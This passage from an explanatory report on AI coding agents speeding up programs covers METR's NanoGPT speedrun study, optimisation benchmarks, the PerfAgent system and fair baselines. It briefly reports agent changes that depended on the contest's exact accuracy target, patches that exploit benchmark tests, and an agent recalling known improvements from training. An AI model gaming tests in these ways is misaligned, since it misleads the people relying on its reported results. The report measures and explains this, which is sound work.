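| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Making people ten times as expensive lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest price the ranking of the two models reverses. The size of the gain depends less on the price. Dividing each horizon by the price of a 1% improvement gives the improvement at which people catch up with the agent. For Opus 4.8, this is 0.12%, 1.3% and 1.4%, from the lowest price to the highest. At the two higher prices, the agent has almost stopped making progress by the time people catch up, so the price hardly affects the result. An engineer can therefore rely much more on the claim that the agent found a little over 1% than on the claim that it is worth $3,300.

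The apple-picking formula fits these numbers surprisingly well for such a simple model. Here the apples are the whole training time, and we assume Opus 4.8 can reach 1.5% of it. People pick 0.4% per $1,000, so the agent's rate must be about 0.63 for the curves to cross at $3,300. With these values, the formula gives a horizon of zero when people are cheap and about $15,000 when they are expensive, close to the $120 and $14,400 in the table.

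If the fit is roughly right, the best time to stop Opus 4.8 was after spending about $1,400, when its gains had reached 0.9%. People would have charged about $2,200 for the same gains, so the agent would have saved about $800. Further spending bought less than the same money would have bought from people. This is a rough calculation from a single run, but it shows that a sensible run can be much shorter than the expenditure horizon suggests.

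METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the ten main changes made by the two best agents. The maintainer would have merged seven, and thought three of those were good optimisations. One was from Opus 4.8, which shortened the training schedule and gave its last stage a larger share of the steps. The other two were from GPT-5.5, which averaged some of the network's weights over time before the final check and rewrote the code that loads training data. The maintainer found the remaining four acceptable but less likely to help on other language models.

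Of the three rejected changes, one had no effect on speed. The other two depended on the contest's exact accuracy target. One of them froze part of the network once accuracy was very close to that target. Without the rejected changes, about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and about half of GPT-5.5's were usable, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have charged about $2,250 and $1,250 for those improvements.

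The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by recombining the same few settings. Record 58, by contrast, came from a person who spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas. Most of them failed, but a new way of pairing up parts of the network's attention mechanism made training 3.1% faster, about twice Opus 4.8's total. An older human contribution, the Muon training method, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, and developers of much larger language models have since adopted it. If there are any improvements that agents can't find, they are probably similar to these two.

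### Stronger models reach further

The most obvious objection is that agents keep improving, and the models in the July study are no longer the best available. In the apple-picking model, a better agent is a taller robot. Suppose an agent with a reach of 0.5 has taken everything it can, leaving half the apples, and its successor has a reach of 0.8. The successor can reduce the remaining share to 20%, and at the rates used earlier, it is worth spending another $2,600 on the new agent before going back to people. Cunningham and Shetty accept this. They expect each generation of models to bring a jump followed by a plateau, and think frequent releases will make the overall trend look smooth.

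The best evidence for such jumps comes from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. They competed in a branch of the speedrun about improving the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. The scores appear to be numbers of training steps. The baseline is 3,290, and the human record is 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap each of five models closed in its best run.

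| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

An agent's gains can level off even when the program could still be made faster. Muse Spark 1.1 gained about one percentage point in roughly its last two and a half days, but Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as Muse Spark did. Fable 5 also doubled its own first-day result by running for another week, so its plateau, if it has one, is well beyond the point where many engineers would have stopped.

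None of these runs reached the human record, so they do not show that agents can surpass the best human work. Some of the agents may also have been remembering that work. In an early trial that started from a November 2024 record, METR found Opus 4.7 planning to apply "known speedrun improvements", which contestants had made after that record and which the model must have seen in training. METR discarded that trial as evidence and also checked that none of its six models knew of any record after the 78th.

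More recent tests support the same conclusion. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its September 2026 release on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on that test.

The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's broader measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that models were still improving at tasks a computer can check but remained weaker at judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Running time is easy to check, so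 agents will probably improve quickly at finding speedups that a short benchmark can confirm. They may improve more slowly at finding ideas like Muon, where somebody has to pick a promising direction long before any benchmark improves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also offers evidence against exhaustion, but on the much larger scale of a whole company's research. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that there was no sign of strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. A research programme can also move on to new problems when an old one stops yielding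 gains, which somebody optimising a single program cannot do.

### Other weaknesses in the forecast

The apple-picking model assumes a fixed number of possible improvements, but a good human idea often creates new ones. In November 2024, a contestant added extra connections between distant layers of the NanoGPT network, which made training 8% faster, and later records kept building on them. Any new component has untuned settings, and agents are best at tuning. An agent that had run out of improvements before such a change could well find more after it. Teams should therefore expect to alternate between people and agents rather than switch once, as the formula implies.

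A second weakness of the July study is that its agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran a great many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A thriftier setup would have been much cheaper but would not have lengthened the horizons much, because even a free agent can't have a horizon above what people would charge for the same improvement. For Opus 4.8, that limit is $3,750 (1.5 times $2,500), compared with the measured $3,300.

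A different setup could also change what an agent finds. METR had the impression that giving agents more GPUs made them slightly more ambitious. In Prime Intellect's runs, the model Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with one set of tools and 46% with another, a difference that is noticeable but small compared with the differences between models.

The formula also assumes that everyone searches at random, but real searchers follow clues. GPT-5.5, for example, found its data-loading improvement by examining how long each training step took. Better clues make a search faster, but they raise the plateau only if they lead the agent to changes it would never have found otherwise. Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether directed search would alter their conclusions much.

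The objection I expect would change the July numbers most depends on what gains earlier agents had already made, so we can't settle it by argument.

 

AI systems had helped with four of the first 77 records. One AI contribution replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another combined two GPU operations, for about 0.9%. Agents readily find changes like these. If Opus 4.8 would have found them too, it would have gained a total of about 3.6% on a program that only people had worked on, more than twice what the study measured.

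Finally, the July study measured agents working alone, but many engineers work alongside them. Combining the two doesn't always help. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time. Newer models seem to help more. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a language model. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

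### Telling an exhausted agent from an exhausted program

An agent may stop finding improvements because it has reached its own limit or because the program can't be made any faster. The results of the run look the same in either case, so an engineer needs evidence from outside the run to tell which limit the agent has reached.

The most direct evidence of whether a program can still be made faster comes from having someone else, or a stronger model, continue from where the agent stopped. On NanoGPT, contestants kept setting records after the 78th, and by July the record was ahead of everything the six agents had produced from that starting point. So the program could still be made faster after the agents' gains ran out.

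The effort engineers need to find each improvement is also informative. If an agent stalls while engineers still find improvements with the usual effort, the limit is the agent's. If the engineers' effort is rising steeply too, the program may have little speed left to gain, especially if it already runs close to a hardware bound.

Sometimes an agent's gains have slowed but not run out. One way to check is to measure how much it gains each time total spending doubles. In the worked example, going from $1,000 to $2,000 picks 12% of the apples, the next doubling to $4,000 picks 6%, and the next to $8,000 picks 1%. A drop like that indicates a plateau. If each doubling yields roughly the same gain, the agent is still making progress, although each improvement costs more than the last. METR describes the newer agents' progress on NanoGPT as L-shaped in one place and as roughly steady per doubling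 in another, which leaves some doubt about whether those agents had plateaued.

Comparing separate runs gives a rough estimate of how much an agent has left to find. Suppose two runs start from the same code, without seeing each other's work, and each finds 20 improvements, 16 of which are the same. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25 improvements within the agent's reach. Together the two runs have found 24 of them, so a third run is hardly worth paying for. With only four in common, the estimate would be 100, and the runs would have found 36. Runs of the same language model tend to have the same habits, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes improvements that the agent could never find.

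The log of failed attempts also helps predict when gains will run out. Hundreds of small variations on the same settings, like GPT-5.5's, suggest that the agent has run out of ideas. Failures are better evidence that the program has little speed left when the attempts were varied and measurements show why each one failed, such as the processor already moving data as fast as it could.

A team can also repeat the run with a new model or after a redesign. If a new model finds improvements from the same starting version on the same budget, the earlier agent was limiting the gains. If the earlier agent starts finding improvements again after a person has redesigned part of the program, the redesign has probably created new improvements that are easy to find. Both comparisons require the team to keep the starting version, the benchmark and a record of what each run cost.

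## What benchmarks show about agents and expert optimisers

METR's speedrun study measured agents carefully, but on only one program. To test them on many, researchers have built benchmarks from the recorded code changes of open-source projects such as NumPy and pandas, which Python programmers use for arrays of numbers and tables of data. A researcher finds a change that made a program faster, restores the code to its state just before that change, and asks an agent to speed it up. The expert's change is called the reference patch, and the agent tries to match its speedup.

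*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to speed up a slow comparison in pandas. The code converted its results to general-purpose Python objects along the way. The expert removed that conversion, which made the test script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the same code, added a shortcut for data with no missing values, and made the script 2.3 times as fast.

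### Four benchmarks and their scoring rules

The benchmarks differ in how they choose tasks, what they let the agent see and what they count as success.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | How it times a patch | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 10 | Generated tests, most of them hidden from the agent | Share of tasks on which the agent matches the expert |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 9 | The project's own unit tests | Reduction in running time |
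| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 9 | One script, which the agent can run | Agent's speedup divided by the expert's |
| SWE-Opt | 102 | 3 | Scripts covering a range of inputs, hidden from the agent | Share of tasks with a detectable change, and its size |

To build the GSO benchmark, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick out changes that looked like optimisations and write performance tests for them. They kept the changes that clearly sped up several tests, then reviewed those by hand. An agent succeeds on a task if its version gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds.

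GSO combines the speedups of the tests within a task using the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the n speedups. With this mean, a large gain on one test can't make up for a serious slowdown on another. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times slower, the geometric mean speedup is 10x, but the harmonic mean is 0.2x.

SWE-fficiency (Ma and Reddi, 2026) uses only changes that didn't modify the project's tests, because an optimisation shouldn't alter what a program does. Its developers wrote a slow script for each task by hand, which took them nearly 200 hours, and kept the task if the expert's gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the timings. An agent's speedup ratio is its speedup divided by the expert's, so an agent that achieves 1.2x where the expert achieved 5x gets 0.24. The developers preferred a ratio to pass or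 fail because a 1.1x speedup is hardly a success where an expert achieved 10x. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios.

*SWE-Perf* (2025) specifies which functions the agent should optimise and uses the project's unit tests to check both correctness and speed. Unit tests are short checks that usually run on small inputs, so they may barely exercise the code that the expert improved.

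*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, draws tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray and measures memory as well as time. It varies the size and type of input, repeats each measurement until the result settles, and counts a change only if it is at least twice the noise. The share of tasks with a detectable change can include slowdowns, so the paper also reports the average size of the change.

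### Scores from 2025 to 2026

When GSO appeared in May 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks and GPT-4o on none. When Shetty and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each task, the models still solved only about 15%. According to GSO's winter 2025 update, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. By July 2026, Opus 4.7 had reached 44.1% and GPT-5.5 40.2%, according to the results table in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*. The table doesn't include Fable 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 on NanoGPT, so the best current agents would probably score higher. GSO also publishes adjusted scores that penalise patches for exploiting the tests.

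Scores on SWE-fficiency look much worse. The highest in Ma and colleagues' paper was 0.225, for Opus 4.5. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* listed 0.348 for MiniMax M3, a figure reported by the model's developer. Ma and colleagues write that agents achieve, on average, less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup. This does not mean that a typical patch gets less than a quarter of the way to the expert's.

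The low figure comes from the harmonic mean. If an agent matches the expert on 99 tasks and has a ratio of 0.01 on the hundredth, its ordinary average is 0.99 but its harmonic mean is 0.50. A failed patch can easily produce a ratio that low, because SWE-fficiency treats the program's speed as unchanged when a patch fails the tests. A failure therefore lowers the score much more where the expert achieved a 100x speedup (a ratio of 0.01) than where the expert achieved 2x (a ratio of 0.5).

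In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the public results on both benchmarks as of 30 April 2026. Five of the eight models they compared show the problem:

| Model | GSO score | SWE-fficiency score | Median speedup ratio | SWE-fficiency tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 |
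| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 of 498 |
| Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 of 498 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 of 498 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 of 498 |

A typical patch from any of these models was about as fast as the expert's. Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which carried a third of the weight in its score. If it had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34, nearly MiniMax M3's score. The median is much more useful to an engineer who wants to know what an agent will probably achieve, but the harmonic mean is better for someone who cares most about the occasional large gain that an agent misses.

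GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% of SWE-fficiency tasks but matched the expert on only 7% of GSO tasks. Differences between the tasks explain some of this gap. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median reference patch changes 140 lines in GSO and 20 in SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. In GSO, 59% of the experts edited code in a language other than Python, usually C or C++, compared with 12% in the sample. GSO's hidden tests also penalise a patch that is fast only on the example the agent saw.

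SWE-Opt reports the weakest results for agents, even though it is recent (June 2026). Agents using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a detectable change in running time on 14.7% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash did so on 17.6%, compared with 93.1% for the experts' patches. Yet GPT-5.2's typical patch matched the expert's on SWE-fficiency, which includes the same three projects among others. The agents in SWE-Opt had no timing script and at most 50 steps, whereas those in SWE-fficiency had up to 100 steps and could run the slow script as often as they liked within them. I suspect these differences explain much of the gap, though nobody has tested this. If so, a team that asks an agent to "make this function faster" without giving it a benchmark should expect results closer to SWE-Opt's.

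### Where agents fell short

Agents often worked on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's speedup among the functions the expert had edited, and found that more than 68% of it came from functions the agent didn't edit. In over half of the cases, the agent had opened the right file for editing. A program can avoid the same work in several places, so editing a different function isn't necessarily a mistake, but in these runs the agents usually gained less speed by doing so.

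Agents also stopped early. On SWE-fficiency, agents that did worse than the expert typically used 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. The runs that beat the expert were the shortest, so the weaker results did not come from running out of steps. In most cases, the agent found some measurable speedup and submitted it.

The agents often made superficial changes. In one GSO task, the expert had rewritten part of Pillow, an image library, with processor instructions that handle several pixels at once. OpenAI's o4-mini only added two compiler flags, although Pillow's normal build was already optimised. In a NumPy task, the same model wrapped a slow operation in new Python code instead of changing the C code underneath. But o4-mini also made a more substantial change to Pillow, which had been counting the frames in a TIFF image file by loading them one by one. The model made it follow the file's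 internal pointers instead, which, according to Shetty and colleagues, changed the growth in running time from quadratic to linear and gave a speedup of about 4.2x on files with many frames.

Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans of what the expert had done and where, and it still succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks in a single attempt, so finding the right idea wasn't the only difficulty. With ten attempts, it solved 21% of the tasks where the expert had written only Python and 4% of the others. This was a 2025 model, and later models do much better, as the jump to 44% on GSO shows. But low-level code remained harder for the newer agents too.

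### Better feedback doubled one model's score

PerfAgent, which Deng and colleagues published in July 2026, is a set of additions to an ordinary coding agent. Before the agent starts, the system runs the slow script under a profiler that records, 100 times a second, which function the program is executing. Unlike Python's built-in profiler, it also records functions called inside compiled C code. A language model then writes a short summary of where the program spends its time. When the agent submits a patch, the system rebuilds the program, runs the tests that the patch could affect, profiles the new version and prompts the agent to continue. It allows up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct one.

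On a NumPy function that replaces text in arrays, the first submission gave a 1.40x speedup and the second 2.36x. An agent working alone would probably have stopped around there, as the comparison agent did. But the profile showed that much of the time still went to creating a separate object for every piece of text, which no change at the Python level could avoid. On its third attempt, the agent wrote a dedicated C routine and reached 5.56x. The fourth removed a repeated measurement of text length and reached 5.87x. The fifth was slightly slower, so the system discarded it.

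Across all of GSO, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 39.2% of tasks with PerfAgent and on 19.6% with OpenHands, the standard agent software for these benchmarks. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the share rose from 26% to 74%. Both comparisons leave out patches that exploited the tests. To find out which additions mattered, Deng and colleagues ran partial versions:

| Version, all with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
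|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Five submissions with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timings and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiles) | 39.2% | 74% |

About half of the improvement on GSO came from making the agent continue and telling it how fast its last version was. Profiles raised the score further. Test results alone lowered it, perhaps because they made the agent cautious, but they helped once the agent had a profile and was attempting larger changes. When the prompt explained how to use the profiler and left the agent to decide when to use it, the agent scored just 16.7% on GSO.

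Extra computing doesn't explain these gains. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times on each task and used the benchmark's own results to pick the best patch. That reached 26.5% on GSO at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent reached 39.2% at $2.88. Each figure comes from one round of runs, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but PerfAgent accounted for 27 of the 34 GSO tasks on which only one of the two agents matched the expert. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that had trouble using the profiles, gained much less, going from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO, or two more tasks.

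Changing the setup made a modest difference in the NanoGPT studies, but here it doubled one model's score. This may be because the agents on NanoGPT already had timings and plenty of room to continue. When an agent stalls on a program after one short run, the easiest next step is to give it a good profile and ask it to continue.

### The July 2026 audit

The reference patches aren't always a stable target. Chen and colleagues ran the patches for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency three times on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors. They checked whether each patch still met the rule that had qualified its task for the benchmark.

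| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch faster in all 12 runs | Original rule met in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf has by far the worst results of the three benchmarks. Its median reference patch changed running time by only 0.03%. The measurements were no noisier than on the other two, so the likely cause is that its unit tests hardly exercise the improved code. We can learn little about an agent from a low score on such tasks, because even the expert's patch often fails to show a gain.

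GSO's figure of 39 is less alarming than it looks, because the expert's version was faster every time in 91 tasks. GSO generally also requires a speedup of at least 1.2x on every selected test, and a patch can easily give 1.3x on one processor and 1.15x on another, passing on the first and failing on the second. Requiring success in all 12 runs is deliberately strict, and it leaves 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency with reliable reference patches.

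For each of those 450 tasks, Chen and colleagues looked at patches from ten public submissions, each pairing OpenHands with a different model. At least one submission matched or beat the expert's reference patch on 384 tasks, or 85%. On 449, at least one was correct and faster than the original code. On the 66 tasks where none matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In about half of these, the best patch used the same general kind of optimisation as the expert's but didn't take it as far.

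The 85% combines the successes of several agents, and no single agent reached it. Ten agents that each matched the expert on 17.5% of tasks would together cover 85% if their successes were independent. Real agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so their individual rates must be higher than 17.5%, but the best single submission beat the expert on only 52% of SWE-fficiency tasks. Running one agent several times and counting its best result also raises the success rate. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 with OpenHands matched the expert on 26% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks in one run and on 68% when they counted the best of five.

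An engineer could get closer to the higher figure by paying for ten runs and choosing the best patch from each set. Choosing is harder in practice than in the audit, where the benchmark's own tests and timings identified the best patch afterwards. The audit does establish that very few of these expert optimisations are beyond every agent, even though the submissions came from models that are no longer the best.

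### Every task begins where somebody found a gain

Every task in the four benchmarks starts from a version of a program just before an expert made it faster. The benchmarks are therefore a fair test of whether an agent can find a speedup when one exists, but they can't measure how often programs have speedups left to find.

Suppose experts have found large speedups in 50 of a library's 1,000 functions, and a benchmark draws its tasks from those 50. An agent that succeeds on 44% of them has rediscovered 22 improvements that the library's current version already contains. Its score would be the same whether the other 950 functions could be made much faster or not at all, so the score doesn't show whether the current version has any speed left to gain.

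The tasks also give the agent information that engineers often lack. SWE-fficiency supplies a slow script that an expert managed to speed up, which shows that a speedup is possible. Finding such a script takes skill. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert's patch and asked it to write a script showing the improvement, 47% of its scripts showed no significant speedup. Chen and colleagues want future benchmarks to start from profiles and reports of slowness and let the agent work out what to optimise. The most direct way to learn about a current program, though, is to run an agent on the current version, as METR did by starting from a recent NanoGPT record.

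A reference patch also marks where one person stopped optimising, not the fastest the code can run. That person may have stopped because the program was fast enough or because a further gain would have made the code harder to maintain. In one pandas task, the expert made a conversion 1.38 times as fast, and GPT-5 Mini, a fairly weak model, made it 1.98 times as fast. The expert's version had therefore left some speed unused on that script. The developers of pandas may have changed the code since, so somebody would have to apply the agent's idea to the current version to find out whether the same is true today.

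The benchmarks also don't record how long the experts worked. GSO gives equal credit for matching a patch that took an afternoon and one that took a month. A score of 44% therefore can't be converted into an expenditure horizon, and it doesn't show whether the agent is cheaper than an engineer.

Finally, a model may have seen the answer in training, because the reference patches were public before the benchmarks existed and language models train on public code. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a patch much faster than the expert's shows ability beyond memory. That is reasonable, but a patch that only matches the expert's may still come from memory. The scores below 5% in 2025 suggest that having old patches in the training data did not help those models much. Later models could have remembered more, so some of the rise on GSO may come from memory. Memory is less likely to explain PerfAgent's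 gains, because the same model matched twice as many experts once it had better feedback.

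## Choosing a fair baseline

Benchmarks come with a baseline, but anyone who speeds up a program outside a benchmark has to choose one. That choice can affect the reported speedup more than the optimisation does. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI system improve a load balancer, a program that spreads the parts of a language model over several GPUs so that none has too much work. The public version, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 540 milliseconds to rearrange the parts. A private version at a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds, and the AI system's version took 3.7. All three balanced the load equally well, so the AI system's version was about 146 times as fast as the public version and about 5 times as fast as the private one.

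The new version was therefore 146 times as fast as the public one and 5.3 times as fast as the private one. Cheng and colleagues give the gain over the private version as 5.0x in their text and 2x in their summary table. Such discrepancies are a good reason to publish raw times, which let readers calculate the gain themselves.

A weak baseline is slower than the best version reasonably available, so it inflates the speedup. People outside the lab had nothing faster than the 540-millisecond version, so 146x fairly measures what they gained. But it overstates what the AI system discovered, because the lab's engineers had already found a 27.6x speedup.

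### Preparing the baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim. An engineer can show that a change makes a program faster by comparing it with the same program without the change, but showing that the program is the fastest way to do a task requires comparing it with its fastest rival. A common mistake is to make only the first comparison and then claim that the program is the fastest.

A reasonable procedure is:

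1. Take the newest version of the old program, including improvements that the maintainers have merged but not yet released.
2. Build it for speed, with the same compiler and optimisation settings as the new version.
3. Run both versions on the same machine, with the same inputs and number of threads, and require the same accuracy.
4. If the claim is about the task, look for other programs that do it and time the most promising ones.
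5. Record the versions, settings, hardware and running times before the agent starts.
6. When the agent has finished, spend the same effort on tuning the baseline.

Finding the fastest rival can take expertise that the engineer lacks. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, advise researchers in that position to ask specialists and say openly that they are unsure.

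Timing the code before any changes prevents an agent from later choosing a slow intermediate version as its starting point. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (2026), the data scientist Max Woolf prompts the agent to time the untouched code, call the result the "True Performance Baseline" and report every later result against it.

### How baselines become weak

Sometimes the baseline is out of date. UMAP is a method for drawing maps of complicated data, and NVIDIA's cuML library runs it on GPUs. Since version 24.10, cuML has used a faster, approximate search for each point's nearest neighbours by default. NVIDIA reports that this cut the running time on a million points from 214.4 seconds to 9.9 seconds, a 21.6x speedup, and on 20 million points from over ten hours to two minutes, a 312x speedup. Someone who tested a new UMAP program against a cuML version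 older than 24.10 could count this speedup as part of their own gain.

Old baselines also make overlapping gains look cumulative. If two teams each report a 2x speedup over the same five-year-old release, combining their work may still give only a 2x speedup, because both may have removed the same waste.

Compiler settings and threads are easy to overlook because they require little new code. In Leiserson's matrix multiplication example, switching on compiler optimisation and spreading the loops over 18 cores together made the program 58 times as fast. An agent that did both and added a small improvement of its own could report a speedup of over 60x.

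Plain code is a weak baseline if a good library exists. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* develops a program, in under 40 lines of C, that is 50 times as fast as the simplest version. That only matches the speed of the BLAS libraries, which numerical programs have long used for this job, so somebody who already calls BLAS would gain almost no speed from it.

Even a library can be the wrong baseline if it is a general one, because its developers give up some speed to handle many kinds of input. Code written for one kind of input should normally be faster, so McGreivy and Hakim warn against treating such a win as evidence of a better method. A fairer baseline is other code written for the same case. If none exists, an engineer can remove the code that the case doesn't need from the old program and time what is left.

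The software used as a baseline may also come in fast and slow versions. The blog post *Debunking the 100× GPU vs. CPU myth* (2010) describes an attempt to reproduce a paper's impressive GPU results. The paper's CPU baseline turned out to use the reference version of LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library, although the chip vendor's version was ten times as fast.

### Splitting a speedup into factors

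When several things changed at once, an engineer can find out what each contributed by timing the versions in between. Suppose an agent reports a 12x speedup, from 420 seconds to 35. Besides changing the code, it turned on compiler optimisation and used eight threads instead of one.

| Version | Compiler optimisation | Threads | Agent's code change | Time | Speedup over previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
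| A | Off | 1 | No | 420 s | – |
| B | On | 1 | No | 210 s | 2x |
| C | On | 8 | No | 70 s | 3x |
| D | On | 8 | Yes | 35 s | 2x |

The factors multiply to the total, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, because the intermediate times cancel: (420/210) × (210/70) × (70/35) = 420/35. If they don't, the engineer has probably timed the same version twice and got different results, or has compared versions that differ in more ways than the table shows.

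Version C contains none of the agent's code but is six times as fast as the original. It is the fair baseline for the code change, which gives a further 2x speedup.

The size of each factor can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose version B takes 210 seconds, of which 50 are work that only one thread can do and 160 can be split evenly across eight threads. Using eight threads cuts the time to 50 + 20 = 70 seconds. The agent's change then removes 35 of the 50 single-threaded seconds, which brings the total to 35 seconds.

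If the agent's change comes before the threads, it takes version B from 210 seconds to 175, a speedup of only 1.2x, and the threads then take it from 175 to 35, or 5x. The total is still 12x, but the speedup from the agent's change is now 1.2x instead of 2x. Both figures are correct for their settings. The more useful one is for the settings people will really use, which usually means adding the new code last.

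A rewrite in another language often changes the algorithm too, and then no version exists with only one of the two changes. Someone has to write that version, either by implementing the new algorithm in the old language or by translating the old algorithm faithfully into the new one. This used to be a lot of work for a program nobody would use, but it is a well-defined job for an agent.

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a collection of eight case studies, includes a real example of a speedup broken into separate factors. One contributor and an agent wrote a library, svb, that decompresses signals from DNA-sequencing machines. The usual method passes over the data three times. Combining the passes gave a speedup of 1.52x, and splitting the data into two streams that the processor can decode together gave another 1.53x. The product is 2.33x,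 and the measured total was 2.32x. Splitting the data needs a slightly different file format, so a lab with files in the old format can see from the separate figures that it should expect about 1.5x.

### When researchers strengthened the baseline

In the years before 2010, many papers reported that GPUs ran programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). Lee, Kim and colleagues checked this in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010) with 14 kernels, including sorting, matrix multiplication and image filtering. When they tuned the code for both an NVIDIA GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7 960 CPU, the GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast as the CPU.

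The larger figures could arise from comparing a GPU with code that used only part of the CPU's capacity. The CPU had four cores, and each could apply an instruction to four numbers at once. Code that used one core and handled one number at a time could reach at most a sixteenth of the chip's peak speed. A GPU that was really 2.5 times as fast as the CPU could appear 40 times as fast when compared with such code.

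Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which made the CPU, and NVIDIA objected to their comparison. In a reply reproduced in DV Hardware's *Intel*, NVIDIA pointed out that the GPU was from a previous generation and that even Intel had found it up to 14 times as fast as the CPU on some kernels. NVIDIA also believed that Intel had run the GPU code without optimising it. That conflicts with Lee and colleagues' statement in the paper that their tuned code at least matched the best published results on each platform.

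The complaint about the GPU's age was fair. In *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues noted that the CPU had gone on sale 16 months after the GPU and was made with a more advanced manufacturing process. They also criticised Lee and colleagues for not describing their input data. For one of the 14 kernels, which multiplies a matrix of mostly zeros, earlier research had found a 35-fold difference in speed on a single GPU, depending on how the program stored the matrix.

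The exact figure of 2.5x is therefore not very reliable, and it applies only to those two chips. But Anderson and colleagues agreed that people often took GPU speedups out of context, and nobody in the exchange defended 100x as a comparison between well-tuned CPU and GPU programs.

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of a fluid. By April 2023, 76 papers on fluids and related problems had claimed to beat a standard method. They judged that 60 of these (79%) had used a weak baseline, two might have, and 14 had made a fair comparison. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

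They applied two rules. Both methods must reach the same accuracy or take the same time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that problem. They then repeated the main results of ten papers with stronger baselines, and in seven cases the standard method won. Five of the ten show how far a result could move:

| Problem | Published speedup of the machine-learning method | Result with a stronger baseline |
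|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (neural operator) | 1,000x | 7x faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (learned correction) | 80x | Slightly slower |
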